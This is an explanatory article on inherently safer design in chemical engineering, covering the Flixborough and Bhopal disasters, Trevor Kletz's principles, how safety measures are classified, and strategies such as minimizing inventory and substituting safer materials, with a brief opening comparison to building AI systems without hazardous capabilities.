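# Inherently safer design in chemical engineering, and whether AI can be built without hazardous capabilities

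## Flixborough, Bhopal and the idea of avoiding hazards

Inherently safer design is an approach developed in the chemical industry in which engineers remove or reduce a hazard instead of guarding against it. Trevor Kletz, a British chemist who advised Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) on safety, set out the idea in the late 1970s, after an explosion at a chemical works near the English village of Flixborough killed 28 people. He asked whether a plant needed to hold so much dangerous material at all, a question that designers seldom considered. The idea spread faster after a toxic gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice. They can train a system that has dangerous abilities and then restrict its use, or try to build one that never has them.

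In chemical engineering, a hazard is a property of a material, or of the conditions in which a plant keeps it, that can cause harm. Dennis Hendershot, a process safety engineer writing in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives the example of chlorine, which is toxic to breathe. Alarms and valves don't change that, so an engineer who wants to reduce the hazard has to change the material, the amount of it or the conditions. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A tank of chlorine poses the same hazard in a desert as next to a school, but a much greater risk next to the school.

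Inventory means the amount of a hazardous material present in a plant. On the day of the explosion, the Flixborough works had 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid much like petrol, in storage. An added protective system guards against a hazard without removing it. Kletz gave a typical list for a plant full of flammable gas in ICI's *Safety Newsletter No.95*, which he wrote in January 1977: detectors to reveal a leak, emergency valves to isolate it, wide spacing in the open air so that the gas disperses, insulation and water spray against fire, and fire-fighting equipment. Such systems sometimes fail, at rates that engineers can estimate, and somebody has to pay for them, maintain them and use them properly.

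### Flixborough, 1 June 1974

Nypro (UK) made caprolactam, the raw material of nylon 6, at Flixborough. At first the works made cyclohexanone, an intermediate in the process, from phenol. An expansion finished in 1972 raised capacity from 20,000 to 70,000 tons of caprolactam a year, and the new plant made cyclohexanone by reacting cyclohexane with air instead. The official inquiry heard 173 witnesses over 70 days and published its findings as the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975).

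At Flixborough, cyclohexane flowed by gravity through a chain of six reactors, each 14 inches lower than the one before, while air and a catalyst entered at the bottom of each. The liquid was at 155°C, well above cyclohexane's normal boiling point of about 81°C, and only the pressure inside the system, roughly ten atmospheres, kept it liquid. If the pressure fell suddenly, much of the liquid would boil at once and come out as vapour and spray.

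On the evening of 27 March 1974 workers found cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5, and the plant shut down. The reactor's steel shell had a crack about six feet long. Metallurgists later blamed the crack on nitrates in cooling water that the works had used to dilute earlier small leaks. At a meeting the next morning, managers decided to take Reactor 5 out, connect Reactor 4 straight to Reactor 6 and start up again. They did not first inspect the other five reactors or find out why Reactor 5 had cracked. The works engineer had left earlier that year and nobody had replaced him, and the people at the meeting treated the connection as a routine plumbing job.

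The two reactors to be connected at Flixborough had openings 28 inches wide, but the widest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. The reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe also needed a bend. Workers welded three lengths into a dog-leg and bolted it between two bellows, the flexible steel sleeves that let pipework expand as it heats. At working pressure, a thrust of about 38 tonnes acted at each of the bellows. The two thrusts would have balanced in a straight pipe, but in the dog-leg they were out of line, so they tended to turn the pipe and forced the bellows sideways, a load that bellows cannot safely take.

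Nobody at Nypro calculated the forces on the pipe. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and the engineers did not consult the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned explicitly against the arrangement. Scaffold poles supported the pipe from below, but nothing stopped it from moving upward. Before restarting, the staff tested the pipe for leaks at 9 kg/cm², although the plant's safety valves would not open until 11. The inquiry concluded that a strength test at the pressure the British Standard required would almost certainly have burst the assembly, and that the disaster would then not have happened.

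The plant started up on 1 April and ran for nearly two months without obvious trouble. On 29 May operators shut it down to repair another leak, and early on Saturday 1 June they began to warm it again. By the afternoon the pipe was hotter and under more pressure than it had been before, though the inquiry judged that conditions were within what careful operators would have allowed. The pipe jack-knifed and both bellows tore apart, leaving two openings 28 inches wide. No witness noticed anything odd more than two minutes before the explosion. The vapour cloud ignited at 4.53 pm, with a force that the inquiry estimated at 15 to 45 tons of TNT.

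The blast killed 28 people, including all 18 in the control room, which stood close to the reactors, as was normal practice. It injured another 36 people on the site and damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories. The toll would have been much higher on an ordinary working day.

Engineers still disagree about what finally broke the pipe. The UK's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) records a later theory from Ralph King, an industrial chemist, that liquid water met the hot cyclohexane, flashed to steam and suddenly raised the pressure. Engineers will probably never settle the question, because the explosion killed the whole control room shift and destroyed the instrument records.

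### The cause of the leak and the cause of its size

The bad pipe at Flixborough explains why cyclohexane escaped, but not why the plant held so much of it or why it came out as a cloud. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd have no doubt that the poor engineering of the bypass was the principal cause, but they add that the consequences would have been much less severe with a smaller inventory, with cyclohexane below its boiling point, or with a control room further away.

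The inventory was large because the process converted very little on each pass. The liquid leaving the last reactor was still about 94% cyclohexane, which the plant distilled off and sent back to the start. With only 6% reacting, the plant had to push nearly 17 tonnes through the reactors to convert one tonne, and return almost 16, all of it hot and under pressure for much of the way. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, calls these repeated trips "free rides" and describes such processes as inefficient as well as hazardous. The reaction is slow, and according to IChemE operators deliberately kept conversion low to limit unwanted by-products. The size of the inventory therefore followed from a choice about chemistry and yield, and nobody seems to have considered it as a safety matter.

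The inquiry drew a narrower conclusion from the same facts. It found that a modification had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant, and that nothing suggested the original design had posed an unacceptable risk. It therefore mainly recommended building and testing modifications to the same standard as the original plant, and having a competent person inspect pressure systems after any significant change. Kletz thought this missed the main lesson. In the December 1980 issue of ICI's newsletter *Fires and Explosions*, he praised the inquiry's thoroughness but wrote that the best prevention in the long run was to develop processes that do not need such large inventories.

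This criticism is a little hard on the inquiry. Its members had deliberately left general questions of plant design to an expert committee that the government was setting up, and in one paragraph of their findings they came close to Kletz's view, writing that money spent on making the original plant safer might often do more good than elaborate safety systems. They also accepted that every part of a plant has some chance, however remote, of failing. This supports Kletz's view, because rules about modifications deal with only one way a large pipe or vessel might break open, while a smaller inventory limits the damage however it happens. But a company could apply the rules on modifications at once, whereas a new process might take a decade to develop and might never work.

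IChemE estimates that 10 to 15 tonnes of cyclohexane escaped at Flixborough, while Edwards (2014), in *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, gives 40 tons. If the lower figure is nearer the truth, cutting the inventory by a quarter or a half would probably not have made the plant safe, since 10 tonnes was enough to destroy it. The inventory would have had to be far smaller, which suggests using a different process. Edwards mentions one that oxidises cyclohexane as a gas and so keeps far less of it at high temperature and pressure.

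### "What you don't have, can't leak"

Kletz did not arrive at the idea entirely alone. In October 1976 ICI held a seminar on what it then called "intrinsically safer" plants, and his January 1977 newsletter reported on it under the heading "What you don't have, can't leak out". The usual way to make a plant safe, he wrote, was to design it, try to think of all the hazards and then add equipment to control them. He compared the problem to the stairs in a house, which he called its most dangerous feature. One can fit a handrail and tack down any loose carpet, or live in a bungalow, which has no stairs.

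On 14 December 1977, Kletz took the argument to a wider audience in a lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry at Widnes (Richard Santo and colleagues, CEP, 2023). The journal *Chemistry and Industry* printed it in May 1978 as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". In Hendershot's summary, Kletz asked whether plants needed large quantities of flammable or toxic materials, whether less hazardous materials would do, and whether high temperatures and pressures were necessary. He wanted designers to ask these questions before they turned to managing the remaining hazards. Others later sorted the answers into four strategies: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify.

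In the article he said he was not suggesting a ban on plants with large inventories. He thought alternative processes would take time to develop and might often prove impossible, and he was sure that good design and operation could control a large inventory where one was essential. He asked that in new plants "we make a low inventory one of our aims". Until then, he said, designers had not consciously considered the size of the inventory and had accepted whatever the design required.

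Kletz's newsletters supply some evidence that designers could do much better. In the 1980 issue he described a new plant for separating liquefied gases, with three similar distillation columns. Its designers went back over the first draft and questioned the need for each vessel and its size. They left out a drum by rearranging the condenser, chose column packing that holds less liquid, and dropped the buffer storage for raw material and products. These changes cut the plant's working inventory from 85 tonnes to 50, and the inventory in its storage vessels from 450 tonnes to nothing. Kletz added that the new design was also cheaper and used only well-known technology. The storage figure may overstate the saving, though, because material now flowed directly to and from the main storage area elsewhere on the site, and the figures do not cover what that area held.

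Sometimes a plant could avoid a hazard by using more ordinary equipment. In November 1978, in ICI's *Is There a Simpler Solution?*, Kletz described a plant with a titanium blower for chlorine gas. Titanium reacts rapidly with dry chlorine, so the designers had specified an elaborate system of trips and controls to keep the gas wet. After a second look, they chose an old-fashioned blower of rubber-covered steel. It was less reliable mechanically, but dry chlorine did not harm it, so the controls could be much simpler. Kletz acknowledged that by the time a company systematically searches for things that could go wrong, it is often too late to change the process, and the company can only add protection.

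ICI switched from "intrinsically" to "inherently safer" because electrical engineers already used "intrinsically safe" for equipment whose circuits have too little energy to ignite a flammable atmosphere. The comparative "safer" suits Kletz's caution. He later described his suggestions as "aims, not panaceas" and said that none of them would work in every case.

### Bhopal, December 1984

The plant at Bhopal belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and made a pesticide called Sevin, whose active ingredient is carbaryl. The substance that killed people was methyl isocyanate (MIC), an intermediate that the plant made in one step and used up in another. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005), the authorities at first approved the plant only to mix pesticide from ready-made components, including fairly small quantities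 of imported MIC, on a site zoned for light industry and commerce. Competition then pushed the company to make its own ingredients. MIC was so dangerous that, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese companies would not store it in large tanks.

MIC reacts with water and gives off heat. On the night of 2 December 1984 water got into a large storage tank, and the heat of the reaction made the MIC boil. About 40 tonnes escaped as a vapour heavier than air, which spread along the ground into the surrounding settlements. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* estimates that the release lasted some 90 minutes.

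The plant had several protections against such an event. The table shows their condition that night. The entries come mostly from Edwards, but the one on refrigeration is from *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*.

| Protection | Purpose | State on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Safe practice during pipe cleaning | Keep water out of the tank | Water got in, possibly through a leaky valve |
| Refrigeration of the stored MIC | Keep the liquid cold, so that any reaction would be slow | Management had cut back on it |
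| Pressure relief valve | Stop the tank from bursting | Opened, and let the vapour out |
| Scrubber | Wash the toxic gas out of the vented vapour | Not operating |
| Flare | Burn the vapour | Out of use: staff had removed a corroded pipe leading to it and had not yet fitted a new one |

The relief valve worked, sending the gas towards a scrubber and a flare that were both out of action. The plant was shut down at the time, but the tank was still full of MIC, which is hazardous whether or not the plant is making pesticide. That hazard is easy to overlook when production has stopped, and a scrubber might then seem unnecessary for a while.

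Estimates of the Bhopal death toll differ by a factor of ten. Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, gives 2,000, and Edwards at least 3,000. *Neurocognitive function in women affected by the Bhopal gas disaster* gives a range of 2,500 to 5,000. The US National Research Council says close to 3,800, and Broughton more than 3,800. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and a reported 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades, and *The Risk Implications of Globalisation* gives 20,000. The estimates differ partly because some include deaths after the first days and others do not. The larger numbers are hard to check because no organised programme followed the survivors' health over the long term and many people who fled the city never came back.

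Union Carbide has long maintained that a disgruntled worker sabotaged the tank by running water into it. Critics reply that the water got in by accident while workers were washing out connected pipes, and that the company was responsible for the condition of the safety systems in either case. Even if the company is right, sabotage explains only how the water got in. The plant could release 40 tonnes of MIC only because it stored that much.

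Kletz argued that methyl isocyanate (MIC) was one of many materials which it is "convenient but not essential to store". The best evidence for this is how other companies responded to Bhopal. Edwards describes an American plant that had been receiving MIC by rail from a factory 1,200 miles away. Within six months of the disaster, it had installed a process that made MIC on site and reacted it immediately with 1-naphthol, the other main ingredient, and from then on it never held more than a few pounds. Many companies, including Union Carbide, cut their stocks of MIC and similar intermediates. Kletz doubted that the people concerned at Union Carbide had ever heard the phrase "what you don't have can't leak", although by then he had been repeating it for seven years.

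Union Carbide's sister plant at Institute, West Virginia, was still storing MIC under a later owner, Bayer CropScience, when a runaway reaction burst a nearby vessel in August 2008 and killed two people. A shield was in place to protect the MIC tank from explosion debris, and the tank did not leak. Bayer then stopped making MIC while it reduced the inventory and built underground storage.

That plant had once made carbaryl without MIC. The pesticide is made from phosgene, methylamine and 1-naphthol, and the order in which they react determines the intermediate. If phosgene reacts first with methylamine, it forms MIC, which then reacts with 1-naphthol to give carbaryl. If phosgene reacts first with 1-naphthol, it forms a chloroformate, which reacts with methylamine to give carbaryl without any MIC. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience*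 (2012) records that Union Carbide used the chloroformate method from 1958 and changed methods at Institute in 1978, the year Kletz's article appeared. The older method would have removed the substance that killed people at Bhopal, but the plant would still have been hazardous because both methods begin with phosgene, which is also a poison gas.

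## What makes a design inherently safer

The older carbaryl process at Institute would have removed the MIC but kept the phosgene. Whether that makes it inherently safer depends on the term's definition, on which engineers agree fairly closely. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) calls a process inherently safer if it reduces or eliminates the hazards of its materials and operations and "this reduction or elimination is permanent and inseparable". It describes inherently safer design as "a way of thinking" about plants that concentrates on removing or reducing hazards rather than managing them. The National Research Council compared this definition with several others and found them consistent.

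Hendershot writes in CEP that the way a design removes or reduces a hazard must be "so fundamental to the design" that nobody can undo it and still have the same process. By this standard, a safety measure is only an added protective system if the plant could go on making the same product in the same way after somebody removed the measure, switched it off or neglected it. An alarm is an added system, because a plant runs just as well with its alarm disconnected. Using water in place of a flammable solvent is inherently safer, because skipping maintenance can't make the water flammable and bringing back the solvent would mean running a different process.

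Neglect won't undo an inherent feature, but companies can decide to change their processes, so "permanent" is a little too strong. *Runaway reactions. Part 2*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a runaway accident at a plant where managers had switched from adding an ingredient gradually, which was inherently safer, to loading everything at the start. They also scaled up the process, and they made both changes without following the procedures for reviewing them. When Hendershot (2008) restated his test in slides for a New Jersey workshop, he wrote only that nobody can "easily" defeat an inherent feature without fundamentally altering the process or plant, which seems closer to the truth.

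### Four kinds of protection

Engineers sort safety measures into four categories: inherent, passive, active and procedural. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, illustrates them with a rotary lawn mower, whose hazard is a sharp blade spinning at high speed:

- An inherent measure eliminates the hazard, or shrinks it until the consequences are tolerable. A string trimmer cuts grass without a blade. Hendershot also suggests sheep or goats, which bring safety problems of their own.
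- A passive measure works by merely existing, with no sensors or moving parts. The mower's deck keeps hands and feet away from the blade.
- An active measure detects a problem and responds to it. A "dead man" switch disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle.
- A procedural measure depends on people following rules, such as wearing steel-toed shoes to mow the lawn.

This is also the usual order of preference. In a 2015 alert, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed inherent controls first and passive ones second, and noted that process safety experts generally prefer to work down such a list. The reason is that each step down needs more things to go right at the moment of danger. The deck only has to be intact, the switch has to sense the problem and act on it, and the shoes protect the operator only if they remember to put them on.

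Hendershot says the order holds "usually (but not always)". A dike, the low wall around a storage tank that catches spills, is passive, but it can crack or already be full of water when the tank leaks. A shutdown system that staff test regularly might well be more dependable than a dike that nobody has inspected for years.

### Sorting the measures against a runaway reaction

Many chemical reactions give off heat, and most go faster as they get hotter. If a reactor produces heat faster than its cooling can remove it, the temperature and the reaction rate drive each other up, which engineers call a runaway reaction. The contents may then boil or decompose, and the pressure may burst the vessel. According to CCPS's *A Checklist for Inherently Safer Chemical Reaction Process Design and Operation* (2004), US investigators identified 167 serious accidents involving reactive chemistry between January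 1980 and June 2001.

Hendershot describes a reaction that could reach 120 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig), or about eight atmospheres, in the worst runaway. The designers put the reaction in a vessel that can withstand 200 psig. The runaway can still happen, but the vessel contains it without any sensor, valve or operator. Hendershot classes the vessel as passive because the hazardous pressure still arises.

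The vessel is one of several possible answers to the same hazard. The table sorts them, using examples from Hendershot and CCPS.

| Category | Measure against a runaway | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Feed in one ingredient slowly, at a temperature where it reacts at once, so that little unreacted material builds up | The speed of the reaction, and a physical limit on the feed |
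| Passive | Build the vessel for 200 psig when the worst runaway reaches 120 | A sound vessel and a correct estimate of the worst case |
| Active | Detect a loss of cooling, then automatically shut off the feed or start a second cooling supply | Sensors, controls, valves and power |
| Procedural | Train the operator to stop the feeds and fully cool the reactor above 75°C | A person who notices and acts in time |

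Feeding the ingredients in slowly is inherently safer than starting a batch with all of them in the vessel. A full batch holds all its chemical energy from the start, and a single fault in the cooling or the temperature control may release it. With slow feeding, the vessel holds little unreacted material at any time, so if the cooling or the stirrer fails, stopping the feed leaves almost nothing to react.

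A person or device still has to stop the feed, so even this option needs active or procedural protection, but it reduces the energy the plant has to handle when something goes wrong. CCPS also recommends a physical limit on the feed rate, such as a narrow pipe, which nobody can override by changing a setting.

A strong vessel protects only against the runaways that its designers foresaw. In 2000 a pipe burst at a chemical plant in Ringwood, Illinois, that had run for over 40 years without such an incident. Staff had left waste in a steam-heated pipe over a weekend, as their procedures allowed. A faulty regulator let the steam get too hot, and the waste decomposed. Water in the waste promoted the reaction, which nobody had known about. The building was empty and nobody was hurt.

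Hendershot sorts the company's response into the same four categories. The inherent measure was to keep water out of the vessels wherever possible. The company found no passive measure for the existing equipment, although stronger vessels might be feasible if it replaced the old ones. The active measures included automatic cut-offs for the steam heating and larger pressure relief devices. As a procedural measure, operators had to empty heated pipes after each transfer.

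Measures to keep water out fall into two of these categories. Removing wet streams from a vessel is inherent. The company also filled some empty vessels with dry nitrogen to keep out humid air, which Hendershot counts as active. The nitrogen protects a vessel only while the supply keeps working.

### Safer than what, and against which hazard

Engineers say "inherently safer" rather than "inherently safe" because no process is free of hazards. Under the definition CCPS wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security in 2010, a technology can be inherently safer only in comparison with a different technology. Even then, it "may not be safe enough to meet societal expectations" (reproduced in a Sandia National Laboratories training course, 2012).

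An inherently safer option does not always carry less risk. In the Sandia course, students compare crossing a country by land with flying. An airliner travels at about 970 km/h and an altitude of 10.3 km, so the hazards are greater in the air. Yet flying is extremely safe because the air transport system manages those hazards so well, as Hendershot points out in Chemical Processing's *Rethink your approach to process safety* (2007). The risk stays low only as long as airlines keep up constant maintenance, training and supervision.

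The comparison also has to name a hazard. Replacing a flammable, toxic solvent with water makes a process inherently safer against fire and poisoning, but if the new process has to run at a higher pressure, it is inherently less safe against bursting. Hendershot thinks it highly unlikely that any technology will ever be inherently safer against every hazard. The 2010 definition also requires a description of the location and the people who might be affected, since a change that protects a plant's neighbours may endanger its workers. The older carbaryl process was therefore inherently safer with respect to MIC, but under this definition it can't be called inherently safer more broadly until the other hazards are compared.

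Inherent safety is also a matter of degree, and it applies at more than one level. Hendershot charts it on two axes, one for the basic chemistry and technology of the process and the other for the parts of the plant, including pipes, pumps, instruments and even procedures. Making petrol always involves a fire hazard, so a refinery's designers cannot make its basic chemistry much safer, but they can keep less petrol in the plant and choose equipment that is harder to misuse.

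Engineers disagree about which designs count as inherently safer. Hendershot describes a small tank that holds exactly one charge of an ingredient for a batch reactor, where too much of it would cause a runaway reaction. Any excess overflows back to the supply tank, and the valve between the tanks cannot connect the supply directly to the reactor. An operator would have to fill and empty the small tank many times to cause an accident. The tank makes a runaway much less likely but no less severe, and Hendershot admits that calling this inherently safer is "more controversial". Similarly, Sandia does not count simplifying a plant as "first-order" inherent safety, because the underlying hazard is still there.

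### Defence in depth, fail-safe design and intrinsic safety

Defence in depth means putting several independent protections between a hazard and the harm it could do. Process engineers usually call them layers of protection. Each layer may fail, but with enough of them the chance that all fail together should be tolerably small. Hendershot credits this approach with significantly improving the chemical industry's safety record. Its weakness is that the hazard remains, so some combination of failures can still release it, possibly by a route nobody foresaw. At Bhopal, the scrubber and the flare were both out of action on the night of the gas leak.

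Inherently safer design can limit how bad the worst accident can be, which added layers of protection usually cannot. A plant that holds one tonne of a poison can release at most one tonne, whatever fails. The National Research Council makes this point about a release of the entire inventory in the worst weather. It also insists that plants need every kind of protection, since some hazards always remain.

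A fail-safe device is designed to put the process in a safe state when the device breaks or loses power. For example, a spring may close a valve if its air supply fails. Nobody has to act, but the hazard behind the valve is as large as before, and the valve may still stick. Fail-safe features therefore make an active system more dependable without making the process inherently safer.

Intrinsically safe electrical equipment, which led Kletz's colleagues to change their terminology, is closer to inherently safer design because its designers reduce a hazard at its source by limiting the energy in the circuits. But this addresses only one hazard, ignition by the equipment, and not the flammable gas around it. Equipment also either qualifies as intrinsically safe or does not, whereas a process can only be more or less inherently safe than another.

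### Borderline cases

Engineers have argued most about the strong vessel. Some call it an inherently safer design, and others call it passive because the runaway still produces the pressure. Hendershot leans towards passive in his 2008 slides, though for one reactor problem he reproduces a checklist with a combined "inherent/passive" heading. His own test supports the passive label, because a company could run the same reaction in a weaker vessel and notice no difference until a runaway. Corrosion could also weaken the vessel without changing the process.

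Distance from houses is harder to classify. The National Research Council includes remote siting under "moderate", one of the four inherently safer strategies, while Kletz and his co-author Paul Amyotte accept that some engineers treat separation as a different idea. Distance lowers the risk but not the hazard. It also fails the test, since a developer can build houses beside the fence without changing anything in the plant. Distance works much like a passive measure, and it needs planning rules to preserve it.

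Suppose a company has a tank that can hold 50 tonnes of a toxic liquid and writes a rule that staff must never put in more than five. As long as everyone obeys, the inventory and the worst possible release are both small. CCPS (2019) lists a system for managing inventory among its examples of minimizing, but Sandia National Laboratories notes that storing less "requires administrative control". One mistaken delivery could break the rule without any change to the process, so the protection is procedural even though it aims to reduce the hazard itself. Replacing the tank with one that holds five tonnes would make the limit part of the plant.

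Making a substance on site and using it at once generally passes the test, but only for the stored substance. Hendershot describes a European company that used to store many tons of phosgene between the process that made it and the process that used it. The company developed a continuous process that starts up when the second process needs phosgene and feeds it straight in, leaving no storage tank for operators to overfill.

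The ingredients may still be hazardous, though. Phosgene is made from chlorine and carbon monoxide, which are both toxic. When Dow Chemical bought a phosgene plant in Portugal, the pipeline that supplied its chlorine held 7,500 kg of the liquid, according to Sandia National Laboratories. Hendershot mentions a process that some waterworks use to make chlorine on demand from salt water, so they need not store chlorine or any toxic ingredient for making it.

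Latex paint combines inherent and procedural safety. Because it is water-based, it is inherently safer than solvent-based paint with respect to fire and solvent toxicity. But its low toxicity can also let microorganisms grow in it, which may spoil the paint and harm users, so manufacturers add a biocide. Hendershot calls the biocide an add-on, "probably best described as 'procedural'", because the protection depends on workers remembering to put it in.

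### When the label matters

Hendershot himself doesn't think these arguments are important. He writes in CEP that if the design of the strong vessel is appropriate, "it does not really matter what you call it". This is sensible advice for an engineer choosing between designs, because the choice depends on how each design could fail and how bad the result would be. A good passive vessel may be a better choice than a weak inherent measure.

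The label does matter when a regulator attaches consequences to it. US federal rules require some plants to complete a safer technology and alternatives analysis by 10 May 2027, and to consider inherently safer measures before the other three kinds. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) reports that EPA proposed in February 2026 to drop this duty for existing plants. While the duty stands, a company can't claim to have taken the preferred option by calling a strong vessel inherently safer, because the rules, as set out in eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, list "pressure vessel designs" as passive.

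The same rules are less clear about the written limit on a tank. They define inherently safer technology as measures that minimize, substitute or moderate the use of regulated substances, or simplify processes, to make releases less likely or less severe. They do not require the reduction to be permanent or inseparable. A company could therefore argue that its five-tonne rule is inherently safer because it minimizes a substance, while an inspector could answer that written controls are procedural.

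How a safeguard is classified can also affect which requirements apply to a plant. Companies must estimate how far their worst release would spread, and EPA's *Double wall tanks and "passive mitigation"* explains that they may count passive protection, such as dikes and enclosing buildings, in that estimate. The second wall of a double-walled tank does not count. If the estimated release stops short of the nearest homes and other public places, and the plant has had no recent accident that harmed people outside it, the company may qualify for much lighter requirements.

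## Four ways to reduce a hazard: minimize, substitute, moderate, simplify

Inherently safer designs reduce hazards in four ways. A company can minimize, keeping less of a hazardous material or less energy in the plant. It can substitute a less hazardous material or reaction. It can moderate, using the same material in a milder form or under milder conditions. And it can simplify, leaving out complications that lead people to make mistakes. Kletz's papers use older names for the first three: intensification, substitution and attenuation.

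### Minimizing

Kletz wrote that the best protection against a leak is to use so little of a material "that it hardly matters if it all leaks out". This protection works even if every alarm and valve fails.

The easiest inventory to cut is often an intermediate that a company stores only for convenience, such as the methyl isocyanate at Bhopal. A European company stopped storing phosgene and made it on demand instead. Its new process had to reach steady operation quickly, because the gas had to be pure enough to use from the start.

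In *Process Intensification* (2004), Etchells, a specialist inspector at the UK's Health and Safety Executive, describes a similar change with cyanogen chloride, a poison gas. One site made the gas and sent it several hundred miles in cylinders, a hundred times a year. The manufacturer then shrank the process to run close to where the gas was needed. The inventory fell from 20 tonnes under pressure to a few kilograms at atmospheric pressure, and the journeys stopped.

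Reactors offer more scope for minimizing than any other equipment, according to Kletz, because many reactions are slow and designers have used large vessels to give them time to finish. Some are slow only because the ingredients mix badly. Hendershot describes a company that replaced the stirred tank in a batch chlorination process with a loop reactor, which mixes the contents much more intensively. The new reactor was a third of the size, each batch took 75% less time, and the process used half as much chlorine, the least that the chemistry allows. If each batch yielded the same amount of product per litre, the smaller reactor could also make about a third more product in a day.

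For reactions that really do need a long time, Kletz suggested using a long thin tube instead of a pot. In theory, 20,000 tonnes of material a year can pass through a pipe 5 cm wide. If the tube breaks, its narrow bore limits how fast it leaks, and closing a valve stops the leak. But pushing the liquid through may take more pressure than is practical.

### How far the damage reaches

Cutting an inventory shrinks the area that a blast would damage, but by a smaller proportion. A blast wave spreads in all directions, so its energy fills a volume that grows with the cube of the distance. The distance at which the blast has a given strength therefore grows only with the cube root of the energy released.

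EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) turns this into a formula for exploding vapour clouds. It estimates the distance at which the pressure wave is still 1 pound per square inch, enough to shatter windows and partly demolish houses. For propane:

distance in miles = 0.0081 × ∛(0.1 × pounds of propane × 46,333 ÷ 4,680)

The 0.1 reflects EPA's assumption that a tenth of the vapour takes part in the explosion. The two large numbers are the energy in a kilogram of propane and in a kilogram of TNT, so the figure under the cube root is the weight of TNT that would make the same blast. A tank of 50,000 pounds (about 23 tonnes) is equivalent to 49,500 pounds of TNT, and the distance comes to 0.30 miles. An eightfold cut in inventory, to 6,250 pounds, halves the distance to 0.15 miles and reduces the area within it to a quarter.

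Smaller cuts achieve much less. Halving the inventory leaves 79% of the radius and 63% of the area, and reducing the radius to a tenth requires reducing the inventory to a thousandth. This is another reason to think a modest cut would not have saved Flixborough.

The distance a toxic gas cloud reaches grows roughly with the square root of the rate at which the gas escapes, because the wind carries the cloud along while it spreads sideways and upwards, thinning out mainly in two dimensions instead of three. EPA publishes tables of the distance at which each gas falls to a concentration the agency sets for it. For the worst case, companies must assume that a whole tank of toxic gas escapes in ten minutes. The table below compares eightfold cuts for an explosion and for toxic releases on that assumption.

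| Release | Full inventory | Distance | One eighth of it | Distance | Share of area left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propane explosion | 50,000 lb | 0.30 miles | 6,250 lb | 0.15 miles | 25% |
| Chlorine, open country | 8,000 lb | 5.9 miles | 1,000 lb | 2.2 miles | 14% |
| Chlorine, built-up area | 8,000 lb | 2.7 miles | 1,000 lb | 0.9 miles | 11% |
| Ammonia liquefied by pressure, open country | 8,000 lb | 1.6 miles | 1,000 lb | 0.6 miles | 14% |

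For the gases, the area is the whole circle a cloud could reach, depending on wind direction. A real cloud would cover only part of it.

Cutting the amount of a chemical to one-eighth shortens the danger distance more for a toxic gas than for an explosion, but the gas endangers people much farther away to begin with. In open country, 8,000 pounds of chlorine could endanger people nearly 20 times as far away as an explosion of 50,000 pounds of propane. The distance estimates are rough, though the ratios between them are probably more reliable. For one release of ethylene oxide, EPA gets 3.6 miles from its own tables, and 2.2 and 2.7 miles from two other models.

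The distance for a gas depends on how fast the gas escapes, so a company can also shorten that distance by slowing the worst leak. Kletz's thin tube does this even if the total amount in the plant stays the same.

### Where minimizing stops working

Smaller equipment can create new hazards. Some of it needs microwaves, high voltages, or higher temperatures and pressures than the plant it replaces. Material may pass through in seconds instead of hours, so the controls have to respond much faster. Etchells also warns that better mixing can make a reaction give off heat faster or change which reaction takes place.

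A small reactor can also quickly fill a large vessel with unreacted material. Etchells describes an organisation whose first laboratory trials of an intensified process converted only 20% of the ingredients. The equipment was small, but several tens of litres of unreacted ingredients built up in a downstream vessel that was not designed to contain the reaction, and the runaway happened there.

Making a substance where it is needed does not help if its ingredients are more dangerous to transport than the substance itself, and local operators may be less skilled than those at a large plant. According to *Safety Analysis for Process Intensification Involving Heat Integration*, some risk assessments have found intensified processes safer than conventional ones, while others have found them only equally safe.

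### Substituting

Substitution takes the hazardous material or reaction out of the plant. Murphy and Ackroyd (2024), in *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, consider it the most robust way to avoid a hazard, provided chemists look for substitutes while still developing the process. Changing a solvent or raw material later is often difficult.

Acrylate esters, which go into paints and adhesives, are a clear case of substitution. For many years manufacturers made them by the Reppe process, which combines acetylene, carbon monoxide and an alcohol, and also needs nickel carbonyl and hydrogen chloride. Hendershot points out that acetylene is flammable and reactive, carbon monoxide is poisonous and flammable, nickel carbonyl is poisonous and may cause cancer, and hydrogen chloride is poisonous and corrosive. Most manufacturers now oxidise propylene to acrylic acid and then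 react the acid with an alcohol.

The newer process still has hazards, mainly fire, so Hendershot does not call it inherently safe, but he considers it clearly inherently safer than the Reppe process. The comparison is easy because the Reppe process also has a fire hazard. Manufacturers of acrylonitrile, a raw material for plastics, have a similar choice. They can combine acetylene with hydrogen cyanide, or they can use propylene, ammonia and oxygen. According to Edwards, the second route has much smaller explosion and toxicity hazards.

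Substitution can also be a small change within a process, as in two examples from Kletz. Helium can be purified by passing it over very cold carbon, but if the helium contains oxygen, the carbon takes up the oxygen and the mixture can explode. Silica gel is less efficient but does not burn. A waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Staff cannot overdose the water, because excess gas will not dissolve.

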